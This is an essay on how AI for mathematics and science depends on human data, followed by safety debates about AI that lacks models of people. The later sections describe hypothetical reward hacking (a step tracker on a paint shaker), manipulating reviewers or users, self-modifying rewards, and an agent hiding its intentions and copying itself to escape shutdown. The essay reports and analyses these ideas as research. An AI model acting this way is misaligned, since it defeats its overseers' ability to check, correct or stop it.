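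Davis doubted that the 48-multiplication scheme was useful, since multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. The same month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Later work kept the count at 48 but made the scheme more practical. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), by the same three researchers, reduced its rounding errors. In October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, by Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, cut the additions and other simple operations from 315 to 204. The best version of Strassen's method needs only 156 of these, so it still has an advantage when multiplications are fast.

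| Year | Method | Multiplications | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | Any |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| 2024 | Kaporin's numerical method | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic's version of AlphaEvolve's scheme | 48 | Any in which one can divide by 2 |

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme and the 48-multiplication scheme solve different problems. Addition and subtraction are the same modulo 2, so AlphaTensor's scheme can rely on cancellations that don't happen with ordinary numbers. The version of the 48-multiplication scheme without complex numbers has to divide by 2, which is impossible modulo 2.

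Even in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor could not have produced any of these 48-multiplication schemes, because it chose its coefficients from a short list of whole numbers and the schemes use fractions or complex numbers. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that a preset list might miss efficient schemes. AlphaEvolve's first program already searched among complex numbers, an important choice that people made before Gemini changed anything. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model searches better than an agent trained from scratch.

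Nor does matrix multiplication require a neural network at all. A method called flip-graph search takes a random walk from one correct scheme to another. When two multiplications share a list, here called A, it can rewrite them as

A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗B⊗(C + C′) + A⊗(B′ − B)⊗C′

Both sides have the same total, so the scheme remains correct. If B and B′ are equal, the last term is zero and the scheme needs one fewer multiplication. This method beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 soon after AlphaTensor set it. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂*, ran over a billion steps a second on one graphics processor and found a way to multiply 7×7 matrices modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record.

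AlphaEvolve's clearer advantage is its range. The same system worked on matrices, geometry and data centres, with a new scoring function for each. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because it could not extend the system beyond its original problems. That slightly understates how far the underlying method can extend, since AlphaDev had adapted AlphaZero's approach from board games to sorting, though this required a new game and a new network.

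### Where new work is heading

AI for science still doesn't need human data where a program can score answers exactly, but the newest work often doesn't use a trained agent either. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, used flip-graph search to improve the best known multiplication count for 207 of 680 matrix sizes. Reinforcement learning from scratch still suits control problems such as the tokamak because they need fast decisions and have good simulators. Models that predict from measurements, such as AlphaFold and the weather models, don't need human text either.

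Systems meant to work across many sciences are moving towards language models. AlphaEvolve's approach has spread beyond Google, and the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. These systems need human text to suggest what to try, but they still use a test to choose what to keep.

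The two approaches can also work together, with a language model designing a search that then runs without one. In August 2026 *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reported progress on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows as the matrices become very large. Mathematicians had already reduced the question to an optimisation problem, and AlphaEvolve helped to design a better program for solving it.

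## Whether AI for mathematics still learns without human data

A matrix multiplication scheme has an exact score because a program can count its multiplications. Most of mathematics consists of proofs, but a computer can check those too if they are written in a formal language. In Lean, a leading formal language, every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. In principle, an agent could practise proving theorems in Lean as AlphaZero practised chess. Its reward would be exact and need no human judge. Its skills would also not have to transfer from a simulator to reality, because a proof that Lean accepts is a real proof.

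The software around the checker can have flaws, though. In *NanoProof*, a paper on an open theorem prover, Kripner and Straka (2026) report that their interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they export every proof and check it again separately.

### What the checker leaves open

Lean can check an agent's proofs, but it doesn't provide the statements to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman et al., 2024) calls this a neglected difference between mathematics and board games. The rules of Go set the starting position and determine who wins, whereas the rules of logic determine only whether a proof of a given statement is correct. A program could print true statements such as 0 = 0 and 2 + 1 = 3 forever without reaching one that would interest a mathematician.

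In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested how much of this choice a program could make. The contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library, list the main results of each file. Gangloff measured properties of each theorem, such as the length of its statement and proof and how many layers of earlier results it rests on, and used the contributors' lists to learn how much weight to give each property. The weighted score ranked a main result above another theorem from the same area 78% of the time. A language model that saw only the statements was right 76% of the time, and combining the two raised the accuracy to 81%.

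The ratio of proof length to statement length reached 69% by itself. A program can calculate that ratio without any human data, so some of what mathematicians value is visible in the structure of proofs. But an agent that pursued the ratio alone could easily go wrong, because a huge multiplication fits on one line and may need a long formal proof, yet is of no interest. Choosing among close variants of the same theorem was harder. Gangloff's score picked the variant that people had singled out in 62% of cases, compared with 26% for random choice. But the score relied on clues from the text before the theorem in its file, which people had written to lead up to it. Without those clues, it was right in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for random choice.

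### AlphaGeometry's synthetic theorems

AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), didn't have to choose good theorems, because it could generate a vast number and learn from all of them. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*:

1. A program builds a random diagram from constructions such as midpoints, parallel lines and circles.
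2. A deduction engine applies rules of geometry until it can derive no more facts.
3. For each fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find the parts of the diagram that the proof needed.
4. If the proof needed a point that the fact itself doesn't involve, the program removes that point from the problem and makes adding it the first step of the solution.

The last step produces practice in adding points to a diagram, which is what makes olympiad geometry hard. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine gets stuck until D, the midpoint of BC, is added. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, and the result follows. One could add endless different points, so trial and error would rarely find the right one in a hard problem. AlphaGeometry's generator works backwards from a finished proof, which already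 contains the useful point. AlphaTensor's artificial tables came with known solutions for a similar reason.

The generator ran on 100,000 processors for three days and produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which required extra points. A network with 151 million weights, random at the start, learned to predict the text of these proofs. Trinh and colleagues then used 30 olympiad problems to test different ways of suggesting extra points to the engine.

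| Source of extra points | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's network | 25 |

GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human mathematics and helped solve only one more problem. But it was a 2023 model that had not been trained in AlphaGeometry's language, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general. AlphaGeometry is better evidence that a small network can learn a creative step of olympiad geometry without training on human problems or proofs. Its network learned by prediction, without reinforcement learning.

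People still supplied the deduction rules, the formal language and the list of constructions. Trinh and colleagues think that including centroids and excentres in the list, which geometers have long found useful, helped the generator rediscover known theorems. The 2025 paper *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* instead uses heuristics to choose the points. Geometry may therefore be unusually easy to automate once someone has built a good engine.

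### What changed in AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 olympiad geometry problems. The first version had solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve about 41. AlphaGeometry2 had a faster engine, a broader language for stating problems and about 300 million synthetic theorems to train on.

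It also added human data. Gemini could translate many problems from English into the system's formal language, and some of the networks that suggested points began as Gemini models pretrained on mathematics. Others used Gemini's network design but started from random weights.

The team measured what pretraining contributed by comparing two networks with about 3 billion weights each, one pretrained and one not. The pretrained network began with a lower prediction error, but after 200 billion tokens of synthetic geometry the two had the same error, and they did equally well on the olympiad problems. They suggested slightly different points, so using both helped the full system.

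In this test, human mathematics gave the network a head start but no lasting advantage in its score. This is what we would expect if the contingency view were right, but the test covers one narrow field where a program can generate as much relevant practice as needed. For most of mathematics, nobody has a program that can derive everything of interest from a random starting point.

### AlphaProof, stage by stage

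DeepMind built AlphaProof for the rest of the olympiad, and it works in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning method. That description omits a stage between the two, in which AlphaProof learned from human-written Lean proofs (about 100,000, by Silver and Sutton's count).

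A proof step in Lean is a command called a tactic, such as one that starts a proof by induction. An untrained network that writes one character at a time would almost never produce a valid tactic. Kripner and Straka, whose NanoProof closely follows AlphaProof's search, give this as the reason for training on human proofs before reinforcement learning.

A version of Gemini translated about a million human-written problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. According to Nature Asia's summary of the 2025 *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, the system trained on 80 million translated statements, about 80 for each original problem. These statements came without proofs. Even a bad translation could be useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

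In the reinforcement learning stage, a tree search guided by the network looks for a proof. Lean carries out each tactic and returns what remains to be proved, which may be several separate goals. In a proof by induction, for example, the agent has to prove a first case and a step from each case to the next. It can search for the two proofs separately but needs both. In NanoProof's version, the reward for a complete proof is

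r = −d

where d is the depth of the proof tree. If the first case takes two more tactics and the other part takes five, the depth is 1 + 5 = 6 and the reward is −6, although the whole proof has eight tactics. The agent therefore learns to prefer proofs that split into short, independent parts. It also practises less on theorems that it proves every time or has never proved, much as XLand's filter dropped tasks that were too easy or too hard.

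For a difficult contest problem, AlphaProof went through one more stage. It generated variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on this curriculum until it could solve the original.

| Stage | Human input |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The text behind the original language model |
| Imitation | About 100,000 Lean proofs |
| Collecting problems | About a million problems, and the text behind the Gemini translator |
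| Reinforcement learning | No new proofs, but Lean's rules, tactics and library |
| Training on variants | The contest problem, which people translated by hand |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. However, some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours.

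In its later stages, AlphaProof resembled AlphaZero in improving itself, since nearly all the proofs it learned from were its own. But it also depended on Mathlib, a library that people had spent years building. Mathlib has more than 255,000 proofs, and an agent can use any theorem in it as a single step in a new proof.

NanoProof, a system similar to AlphaProof, first trained on mathematical text, Lean code and about 93,000 proofs from Mathlib, though it didn't start from a large general language model. Using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, it proved 50.8% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of olympiad and undergraduate exercises, with 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover, which builds on a large language model, reached 99.6%. They consider it an open question which approach would do better with equal compute.

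### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Minimo, which Poesia and colleagues built, comes much closer to starting from nothing. It uses one small language model, initialized with random weights, to generate statements and guide the search for their proofs. It receives only the axioms of one subject, either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory.

A random network would produce gibberish on its own, so Minimo restricts it to symbols that can continue a grammatical statement. During proof search, the environment lists the legal steps and the network only ranks them. The difficulty that led AlphaProof's designers to use human proofs can therefore be solved without human data, at least in a small formal system.

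Early on, Minimo could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, but it also learned from failed attempts. If it derived 2 + 1 = 3 while trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, it recorded 2 + 1 = 3 as a success. Each round of training also taught it which statements were hard to prove, so it could propose harder ones in the next round. Without learning from failed attempts, it reverted to easy conjectures.

In each subject, Minimo went through only 1,000 conjectures, in five rounds of 200, compared with AlphaProof's 80 million statements. Its longest proofs grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also became better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and an introductory Lean game, neither of which it had trained on.

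Minimo's conjectures became more complicated without becoming more interesting. One of the hardest in group theory was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the element that leaves others unchanged. The conjectures didn't become more interesting mainly because Minimo never adds a theorem to its library, so it has to prove everything from the axioms again.

Suppose each theorem in a series of 20 uses the previous one twice, and the first uses an axiom twice. An agent that stores its theorems needs 40 steps to prove the whole series. If it can use only the axiom, the last theorem alone takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. Minimo did not store its theorems, so it had no practical way to build a deep theory, however well its network learned to search.

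Storing theorems would raise the question of which ones to keep. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) note that larger systems of this kind, which start from language models, also drift towards artificially complex statements. They treat theorems as a network in which similar ones are linked. If the network is well connected, a system can grow its collection of proved theorems exponentially by moving at random from known theorems to their neighbours. They propose a measure of diversity to keep the system from collecting minor variations, though the theorems it collects could be diverse and still uninteresting.

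### PatternBoost: searching for examples

Some mathematical questions can be answered with an example rather than a general proof. PatternBoost (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) learns to find such examples from its own best attempts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains it with the classic problem of how many lines can join a given number of points if no three points form a triangle.

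A simple search first adds and removes lines to produce many triangle-free drawings. A Transformer then learns to imitate the drawings with the most lines and generates new ones, which the search improves. With 20 points, the best possible drawing splits them into two groups of 10 and joins every point to all 10 in the other group, which gives 100 lines. The network could learn this pattern from good drawings even if nobody had described it.

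Charton and colleagues used PatternBoost to find a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years, and the best known answers to several other old problems. Its success varied from problem to problem. People chose the questions and wrote the scoring functions, but the network's training examples came from the search itself. The method therefore made a mathematical discovery without learning from human proofs or text, though it is limited to objects that a program can build and score.

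### Language models take the lead

General language models did better at the next olympiad than AlphaProof's combined system had the year before. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limits. Google DeepMind said it had trained Gemini by reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and had given it a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to using more computation on each problem.

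Reinforcement learning was therefore important to both, but it came after pretraining. In formal mathematics, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes systems that give a general language model access to Lean and, without further training, rival specialised provers on standard tests.

The results of 2026 were far beyond olympiad level. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's language model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

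According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude is a language model pretrained on a large body of text and other data, then trained further, partly with reinforcement learning. Human mathematics contributed through both Alpöge's guidance and Claude's training.

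*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". His prediction fits Silver and Sutton's argument for rewards that don't depend on human opinion. It does not support starting without human data, because Claude started with it.

Two other achievements of 2026 relied on human mathematics more directly. Gangloff notes that Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely autonomously. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of every finite group. In both cases, people had already proved the theorem, and the AI had to fill in enough detail for a computer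 to check the proof, which takes great skill.

### How much the human mathematics contributed

Since 2020, learning from scratch has produced leading results mainly on problems where a program could score a finished object, such as AlphaTensor's multiplication schemes and PatternBoost's counterexample. The first AlphaGeometry is the best example involving proofs, though it relied on an engine that people had designed for geometry. In the rest of mathematics, every leading system discussed here started from human text, human proofs or both.

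This record can't show whether the human mathematics was necessary or just a cheap way to start. AlphaGeometry 2's comparison points towards a cheap start, and Minimo shows that even a random network can begin to prove theorems. But neither had to find its way around a subject as broad as Mathlib. To separate the possible contributions, researchers could train a system like AlphaProof several times with the same compute and remove one human input each time:

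- **The pretrained language model.** A random network would choose from a list of legal steps, as in Minimo, but keep AlphaProof's proofs and problems. This would show how much general text had helped.
- **The human proofs.** The system would still practise on human problems. Poesia and colleagues mention two earlier provers, TacticZero and rlCoP, that learned this way by reinforcement alone, but not at AlphaProof's scale.
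- **The human problems.** The system would invent its own and then take the same olympiad test. If it did badly, the test would suggest that people's main contribution had been to choose what to practise.
- **The library.** The system would receive only axioms and would have to build its own definitions and lemmas.

Removing only one input could make it look less important than it is, because a pretrained model may have trained on the same proofs in another form. The strictest test would remove all four inputs, and a fair version would need far more compute than Minimo had.

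The library would probably be the hardest to replace. Gangloff found that a new definition's later use in other results predicts whether mathematicians will consider it important better than the definition's own properties do. An agent without human data would have to keep many definitions for a while and see which ones helped it prove things. It could measure this in its own work, but only after using a great deal of computation on definitions that led nowhere.

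## What the change meant for AI without human models

An agent that built its own mathematics from axioms would waste a lot of computation, but it would also learn very little about people, which some safety researchers see as an advantage. Before GPT-3, they could hope that powerful AI might know little about people by default, since the most impressive systems had learned from games. Language models made this much less likely, because a network that predicts human text has to learn a lot about how people think.

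### The case for AI that knows little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for AI without human models. They worried mainly that a system is harder to check if it knows what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the engineers who review the design like it. If the AI knows only about transport, the design is probably good. If it also knows what impresses engineers, it may have aimed to impress them instead of designing a good system.

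Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good and the engineers approve all of those. Then

P(good | approved) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q)

where q is the share of bad designs that they also approve. If the AI knows nothing about its reviewers, q might be 0.1, and an approved design is good 91% of the time. If the AI has learned to please them and q is 0.8, the figure is only 56%.

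Some of this problem remains even without human models. Developers who keep rebuilding a system until they like its designs may end up selecting a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure from training because it acts on the system less often.

They also thought that knowledge of people would make mistakes more dangerous. A system that pursues the wrong goal can do more harm if it can manipulate the people who might stop it. A bug that reversed its goal would be worse if the goal concerned human welfare than if it concerned puzzles. One of their more speculative concerns was that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

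Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider these arguments decisive, but they wanted more practical work on systems without human models, because almost all the practical work in AI safety assumed that the system would learn about people. They thought there was so little of it because, even if someone built a machine that was superb at proving theorems, it was unclear how people would use it to bring about a better future.

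In May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea called "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a powerful system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the network's internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything else.

### Garrabrant and Shah on AI for science

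In February 2021, Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the idea with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant claimed that AI may be able to do very strong science without modelling people, that such an AI may be much easier to keep safe, and that it may be enough to save the world from the dangers of more general AI. Garrabrant gave the last claim only a small probability, but thought the whole idea likely enough to deserve much more attention.

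Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019 and now concerned what overseers can detect. With twenty years of effort, overseers might learn to tell whether a network is thinking about physics or about people. But if the network has to think about people for legitimate reasons, overseers must tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones, and Garrabrant saw no hope of that. It would be easier to keep the system from thinking about people at all.

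Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also thought that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who trains it. A system that does physics needs to know little about people even if physicists train it, while one that sells things needs to know a lot.

During the conversation, Shah qualified this. Feedback on a system's results may reveal little about the people giving it, but if they also judge how the system reached those results, they teach it something about how people think. Shah guessed that judging the process might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a figure he admitted was made up. For a marketing system it would add perhaps 1%, since that system would need to know so much about people anyway.

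But a system that learns only from results has its own danger, because it may learn to reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which danger was greater, and wanted people to work on both.

Shah expected AI without human models to be the safer choice as long as it was only somewhat smarter than people, since an AI can't easily trick people it knows nothing about. He was much more afraid of one far beyond human level. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever.

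Shah's biggest doubt was whether AI without human models would work at all. He accepted that such AI could do some science, and named AlphaFold as an example. But to learn general reasoning without people, an AI would need something like a rerun of evolution, and Shah thought learning from people would usually be far easier. Garrabrant replied that designers could shorten the search by building in what they know about good decision-making.

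### What the turn to language models ruled out

Shah's prediction has held up well. The leading general reasoning systems of late 2026 were all first trained on human text, even those that prove theorems, a task in which a proof checker could have replaced human judges. The successful systems that don't use human text, such as AlphaFold and AlphaTensor, each do one kind of task.

Garrabrant's view that the task largely determines how much a system learns about people has held up less well. AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms to multiply matrices, a task that requires no knowledge of people, but it relies on Gemini, which learned a great deal about them in pretraining. A program scores only AlphaEvolve's results, as Garrabrant would have wanted, but that makes little difference to what Gemini has already learned.

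General AI without human models may still be possible. Shah's prediction was about which method is easier, and the success of language models doesn't show that the harder method is impossible. Self-play pretraining might produce general reasoning with little knowledge of people, though it is currently a long way from producing a system that can do science.

The evidence better supports the view that the route narrowed to specialised systems. That is a serious setback for Hubinger's proposal, because a system as narrow as AlphaFold can't plan research, let alone help make other AI safe.

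Perhaps the turn to text changed little, because competition had already made AI without human models impractical. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher in the audience for the 2021 conversation, asked how an AI that couldn't deal with people would compete with others or help solve the safety problem. Garrabrant suggested that it might help invent brain scanning, which could let people run simulated human researchers, but he had no detailed plan. Shah agreed that such systems would probably be uncompetitive. He also thought developers would have turned to human feedback without encouragement from safety researchers, because it is much easier than writing a reward function.

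Competition explains why companies would not have kept selling AI that knew nothing about people, but DeepMind and OpenAI had spent heavily on game-playing agents they did not expect to sell. If one of these projects had produced a general agent, researchers might have been able to study its goals and habits before anyone taught it about people. Language models gained general ability and knowledge of people at the same time, so researchers never had that chance.

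### How agents trained from scratch can learn about people

Even if learning from scratch had remained the leading approach, its agents might still have learned about people. An agent that trains with other agents has to anticipate what they will do, as XLand's agents did when they hid from or chased their co-players. This may matter for Ineffable Intelligence because Wojciech Czarnecki, who Kahn reports will oversee its science team, specialised at DeepMind in training many agents together. In one project, teams of agents learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena.

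An agent's model of other agents isn't necessarily a good model of people, but the cooking experiments suggest that training with more varied partners brings it closer.

An AI may not need to know much about people to be dangerous. In 2021, an audience member pointed out that an AI might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant thought the ability to reason about agents in general was less worrying than detailed knowledge of people, but feared that an AI might need that ability to do anything very powerful.

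An agent can also learn about the people who built its training world. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designers. A world built to teach Ineffable's agent would show what its designers thought was worth learning. To rediscover language, as Huang and Lin hope it will, the agent will probably also need someone to talk to.

The reward can also lead an agent to learn about people. Silver and Sutton suggest signals such as sales, likes and income, all of which depend on what people do. An agent rewarded for likes has a strong reason to find out what people like. If it never stops learning, as Sutton wants, it will keep learning about people for as long as it works with them.

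### Silver and Sutton's adaptable reward

Silver and Sutton want their agents to learn some things about people, because they need a way to make the agents do what users ask. Their second neural network is meant to do this by setting the reward and adjusting it in response to the user's feedback. They argue that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning, and correct the agent's goal if it turned out to be wrong.

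On a DeepMind podcast, Silver applied the idea to a thought experiment in which an AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, covers the world with them. He said that an AI built to support human well-being would notice when the paperclips began to distress people, and would then change what it was optimising. He didn't claim to have the answers, and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

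In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argued that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce an agent that cooperates only as long as cooperation benefits it. He agrees with them that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, so he isn't defending language models.

He first objects that an agent can raise its reward in ways nobody wanted. Suppose the reward for improving a user's fitness is

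r = w₁ × (steps, in thousands) + w₂ × (hours of sleep)

and both weights are 1. If the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours, the agent earns 15. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent takes the user's step tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker. If the tracker then records 60,000 steps, the agent earns 67. The reward network could respond by cutting w₁ to 0.1, but cheating would still earn 13 and honest help only 7.8. Setting w₁ to zero would end the cheating, but also the agent's reason to get the user walking.

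As Byrnes understands the proposal, the network chooses among many such combinations. He thinks every one of them would lead a sufficiently powerful agent to do something dangerous, so choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes acknowledges he may have misunderstood the proposal, which Silver and Sutton describe only briefly.

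Byrnes's next objection is that an agent may come to want something other than its reward. It judges new plans by what it has learned to value, which can differ from the reward those plans would bring. Many people, for example, refuse to try addictive drugs even though the drugs would be rewarding. Some addicts take medicine that changes how a drug affects them. That may be wise for a person, but if an agent altered its own reward, developers would find it hard to predict what it would end up trying to do.

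Developers can now deal with such problems by turning the agent off, changing the reward or the training world, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to make companies a lot of money. He thinks it will fail when agents become good enough at planning to treat their developers' intervention as an obstacle. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an agent that expects its developers to shut it down might hide its intentions and copy itself elsewhere.

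### What language models inherit from people

Byrnes thinks that an agent trained by reward would be ruthless by default, but that a language model usually isn't. A language model learns to write what people wrote, so it also picks up their ordinary habits of politeness and cooperation. Byrnes takes a language model's kind behavior as some evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent to people.

When an agent trained by reward watches people, it gains only information. If it sees a man join a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later, it learns how to get ice cream, but not that it ought to wait its turn. Most people feel some need to fit in and follow norms, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward system. Nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward function for an AI.

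An AI can therefore know a great deal about people without caring about them. If Byrnes is right, AI systems differ in both respects.

| System | Knowledge of people | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Almost none | It can only choose moves in a board game |
| STEM AI, if it works as intended | Little | Its narrow subject and developers' inspections |
| Language model with further training by reward | Extensive | Habits from human text and later training |
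| Agent trained by reward in a world with people | As much as its reward makes useful | Whatever its reward has taught it |

The agent trained by reward among people combines the main dangers, because it could learn how to manipulate them without acquiring any human restraint.

Language models also inherit bad habits, however, since people write lies and threats. Their restraint may not last, either. In April 2025 Byrnes saw a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour in models trained with more reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Reinforcement learning has become more important since then, so a language model's kindness is probably weaker evidence now than when he wrote.

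### Objections to Byrnes's argument

One reader of Byrnes's post thought companies would have to solve much of the problem before they could build very powerful agents. AlphaZero became superhuman in games where it was almost impossible to cheat, but an agent rewarded for writing research papers might only learn to write papers that look good. Its real ability would then stop improving until its developers found a better reward.

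Byrnes replied that a company could wait until it was sure of the result. For example, it might reward an agent for earning a billion dollars only after checking that the money was in the bank. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes thinks this approach would work until the agent could take control of the reward, but that it wouldn't produce reliable safety research, because people can be convinced by a bad argument and never discover the mistake. The reader disagreed because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. If that is true of safety research, AI could do much of the work while it was still weak enough to control.

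Another reader doubted that an agent would learn to coerce people for good feedback, because it would be too weak to do so while its values were forming. The reader thought the agent would more likely acquire some strange goal that matched its reward only in training. Byrnes answered that a chess program may learn early that losing its queen is bad, but later discover when to sacrifice it, and that a powerful agent would keep exploring in the same way.

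A third reader suggested that people care about the world because of what they inherit from evolution and culture, and that an AI would have to get that concern from its design or from imitation. If so, that is a reason to start with human data even if an agent could become just as capable without it. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because people also learn by reinforcement and some very ambitious people are kind. But he has spent years looking for one and doesn't claim to have found it.

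Shah is more hopeful that developers will notice problems in time. He was leading Google DeepMind's work on the safety of general AI when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. He accepted that AI might behave differently once it was powerful enough to take over, but thought researchers could already make progress on overseeing superhuman systems and understanding how they work internally. Much of that progress now comes from studying language models, which often reason in human language, so it may be less useful for an agent that has developed its own way of thinking.

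An AI's purpose determines whether it is better for it to know less about people or to inherit their restraint. If it works on a bounded scientific problem and has no contact with the outside world, ignorance of people is a good safeguard because it works whatever the AI's goals are. An AI that works with people will learn about them anyway, so it matters more whether it has any reason to treat them well. Training on human text gives it at least an imperfect reason, while the reward Silver and Sutton propose would have to create one.

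### What this means for Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable's investors regard the absence of human data as a strength. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) is named after a move that contradicted two thousand years of Go wisdom and helped AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It describes Ineffable as the next step in research that has "progressively stripped human priors from AI". Byrnes sees a danger in the ability to find such moves, because people can't easily judge a plan they don't understand. He points out that other DeepMind researchers were working on a method called MONA to stop AI from carrying out such plans.

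Byrnes quotes Silver as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026), Silver has also committed to donate all his personal gains from the company. That may make him less tempted to put profit before safety, but it doesn't determine how a superlearner would treat people. Huang and Lin describe what a superlearner might discover but don't discuss how to control it. The adaptable reward is an attempt to provide that control, but Silver himself considered it unfinished.

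Training in a simulated world would give Ineffable some protection. An agent confined there couldn't act on the real world directly, and its developers could watch how it treated other agents that got in its way. If the simulation contained nothing about people, the agent might at first come close to the AI without human models that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

But Huang and Lin hope the agent will go on to design medicines and materials, which would eventually require it to exchange information with people. By then, its goals would already have formed in a world without people. If Byrnes is right about the ice cream queue, the agent would quickly learn what people want and how they behave, but would have no reason to care what happened to them.
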